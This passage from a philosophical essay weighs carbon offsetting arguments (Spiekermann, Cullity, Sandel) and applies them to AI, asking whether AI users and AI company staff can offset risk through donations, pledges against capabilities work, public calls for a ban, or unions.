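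Spiekermann is more worried about people's motives. Two travellers might each pay £2.31 today to offset their emissions. One has resolved to offset excess emissions or, if that becomes impossible, to avoid them. The other will offset only while it is cheap. If offsetting became popular and the price rose sharply, the first would pay or fly less, while the second would stop paying and keep flying. Spiekermann suspects that many buyers are like the second traveller, and cites evidence that higher prices reduce demand for flight offsets and green electricity. If he is right, voluntary offsetting works only because few people do it, and it gives the false impression that Western lifestyles don't need to change.

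Baras sees no close connection between buying cheap offsets and having weak motives. He thinks that if flying and offsetting is otherwise acceptable, a person with good motives can do it at whatever price the seller charges. This seems right about an individual traveller, since someone who pays £2.31 might also be willing to pay £50. Spiekermann himself thinks a proper offset makes excess emissions permissible, although he notes that some Kantians and virtue ethicists would disagree. His argument is a better reason not to rely on voluntary offsets as climate policy than it is an objection to individuals who buy them.

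Mina could ask herself whether she would cancel her subscription if offsetting it cost $20 a month instead of 36 cents. If she wouldn't, her donation may still do some good, but a campaign to slow AI down couldn't count on her to give up anything she values.

### Is it unfair not to join in?

Sandel fears that offsetting undermines shared sacrifice, but offsetting can also be a way to take part in it. In *Climate harms*, Cullity (2019) argues that most well-off people act wrongly if they don't offset their emissions, because they unfairly fail to join a worthwhile collective effort.

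Cullity starts with the harm that one person does. He conservatively estimates that a lifetime of emissions in a high-emitting country causes about a quarter of a death and 290 other serious effects, such as the loss of a livelihood. To offset a lifetime's emissions, including those already produced, someone halfway through life would pay about $500 a year. Saving that money seems a poor reason to leave others in danger. But he isn't sure that the expected harm alone obliges anyone to offset, because so many others are also responsible. Governments could act, voters could make them, and people in the future could protect themselves.

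Another view is that people should work for new laws instead of offsetting. The Great Smog of 1952, caused largely by coal smoke, killed about 12,000 people in London, and Parliament responded with the Clean Air Act of 1956. Until then, it was perhaps acceptable for a householder who supported the law to keep burning coal, since the main failure was the government's. Broome defends offsetting but thinks political action does more.

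Cullity agrees that people have a reason to support political campaigns, but denies that this reason replaces their reason to offset. People who offset are doing something worthwhile together while they wait for better laws. Someone who doesn't join in is like a passenger who rides the bus without a ticket, who may not harm anyone but is unfair to everyone who pays.

Suppose 400,000 people offset their lifetime emissions. By Cullity's figures, they would prevent 100,000 deaths and more than 100 million other serious effects, at a total cost of $8 billion. If you could achieve this alone for $500 a year, it would clearly be wrong to refuse. Cullity thinks $500 a year is also too small a cost to justify refusing when you would achieve it with others. If twenty people can save someone from a burning building together, none of them may limit their effort to a twentieth of what a lone rescuer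 would owe.

The comparison with the fire is doubtful, because the rescue might fail if one person held back, whereas the other 399,999 people will prevent just as much harm whether or not you offset. The same reasoning would also support joining the people who pay for malaria treatment, where $8 billion could save at least 1.6 million lives at the prices Stefánsson cites. Cullity accepts that nobody can join every worthwhile effort, and would excuse someone who already spends all they can on more important ones. Emitters have an obvious reason to choose carbon offsetting, since they helped cause the problem, but Cullity wants his argument to work even if they bear no responsibility for it.

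If Cullity is right, offsetting answers the complaint that you left the work to others. He leaves open whether flying and offsetting is as good as staying at home. His argument also requires offsetting to be worthwhile as a practice. If it keeps people content with business as usual, there may be no good reason to join, so Sandel's objection matters more to Cullity than to someone who considers only net emissions. Cullity points out that the damage may come from promoting offsets as a solution rather than from buying them, in which case a traveller could avoid it by paying for tree planting without claiming that this is enough.

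For AI, it matters whether there is already a shared effort to join. In Cullity's example, a group of friends ought to make a film together but never get round to it, so none of them has a reason to go to the studio alone and start filming. Few people offset their AI subscriptions, so Mina isn't letting down an established group by not offsetting hers. But many people already fund safety research or campaign for AI laws, and she has a reason to help them whether or not she uses a chatbot.

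### Is paying quietly enough?

If a harmful practice continues partly because people treat it as normal, those who recognise the harm may have a duty to say that it is wrong. A private donation doesn't fulfil this duty. A public one might, but colleagues who learn that an engineer gives away a tenth of her salary to make up for her job could conclude either that the job is harmful or that a tenth is enough to make it acceptable.

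In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński address people who joined AI companies to make AI safer but believe the race between these companies is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or in humans losing control. Many of these people would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks. Ishual and Bagiński urge them to say so publicly.

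A commenter on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* refused to call for a ban, because it seemed politically unrealistic and governments would probably implement it badly. The commenter also doubted that safety was hard enough to make every current plan fail, and thought it would be more useful to advocate policies with a better chance of success. These are good reasons for the commenter not to call for a ban, but weaker reasons for someone who wants one to stay silent, since a policy may be unrealistic partly because the people who favour it don't say so.

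Others wondered whether speaking out would make much difference. One person would have been shocked if more than 50 of the companies' thousands of employees spoke out. They doubted that a handful would matter when the famous AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton has already given similar warnings and the chief executives have not. A handful may not matter, but that is a reason to organise many people to speak at once. An employee who worries about being the only one could promise to sign a statement once a hundred colleagues have agreed to sign it.

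### Which pledge should AI company staff make?

An OpenAI researcher started the 2026 discussion about pledges by proposing that safety staff refuse capabilities work and take on a project only if they thought it did more good than harm, even if the company called it safety work. They would try not to be swayed by promotions or colleagues' respect, and would keep in touch with people outside the leading companies whose views on safety they valued, so that somebody could criticise their plans. The researcher had followed roughly these rules for five years, studying how reinforcement learning from human feedback goes wrong but not trying to make it work better.

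The alternative was to donate part of one's pay to safety causes. One critic distrusted this kind of economic reasoning as a way of escaping moral obligations, a view close to Sandel's.

Another critic named three useful purposes a pledge could serve. It could stop standards from slipping as people get used to things they would once have refused, show outsiders that they can trust the signer, or help the signer resist pressure from the company. The critic thought a promise to donate would achieve none of these, and that if the promise only committed people to doing what they believed was good, they should do that anyway.

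The critic is mostly right. Colleagues can notice when someone breaks a rule against capabilities work, but a donor can move to increasingly dangerous projects without breaking any promise. The donor also needs a salary to keep giving, which makes it harder to defy the employer. The critic is less convincing about trust. Giving away a tenth of one's pay is expensive and easy to prove, whereas outsiders can rarely see what a researcher works on. But the donation is only evidence that the donor cares about safety, not evidence about their work, and "safety causes" is vague enough to include groups that speed AI up.

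Someone suggested that employees could resist pressure by giving nearly everything they earn above about $100,000 a year to an ineffective charity chosen at random. An employee who earns $500,000 and gives $400,000 to causes they love still has a strong reason to keep the job and do whatever the company asks. If the $400,000 goes to something they don't care about, that reason mostly disappears. Bailey's promise to give away everything above what he could earn elsewhere would remove his personal gain from keeping the job, but not his wish to keep funding good work.

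The drawback is that $400,000 a year could pay for a lot of safety research, so the pledge that best protects an employee's judgement offsets almost none of the harm of their work. The pledge might still be worthwhile for someone who helps decide whether a dangerous system is ready to release, because their judgement could matter far more than their money.

The pledge against capabilities work has problems too. One participant argued that refusing such work is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing good, and that employees should instead choose projects close to the best they could do, counting any acceleration as a harm. The reply was that people tend to overestimate the good they do and underestimate how much they speed AI up, so a strict rule helps correct the bias. That seems a good reason to prefer a strict rule, at least for people whose careers depend on what they conclude. But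 the original pledge also asks people to judge whether each project does more good than harm, and another participant warned that this could encourage them to rationalise.

Others thought people worried about AI should promise not to work for the leading companies at all. If many did so publicly, each would know that the others were worried enough to turn down a well-paid job. A sceptic answered that people take even public promises lightly when they become hard to keep. Every pledge has this problem, though a missed donation is easier to detect than a research project that drifts towards capabilities work.

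The participant who proposed donating argued that safety spending would rise many times over if every employee gave a tenth of their pay. No other pledge in the discussion would raise nearly as much money. But most employees presumably don't think their work needs an offset, so few would join unless donating became a normal part of the job.

The same participant also suggested that staff form a union to bargain over safety. A union could change what a company does, while a donation mainly pays other people to deal with the results. An employee could still join a union, refuse capabilities work and donate a tenth of their pay, as long as the donation didn't become an excuse for accepting work they would otherwise have refused.
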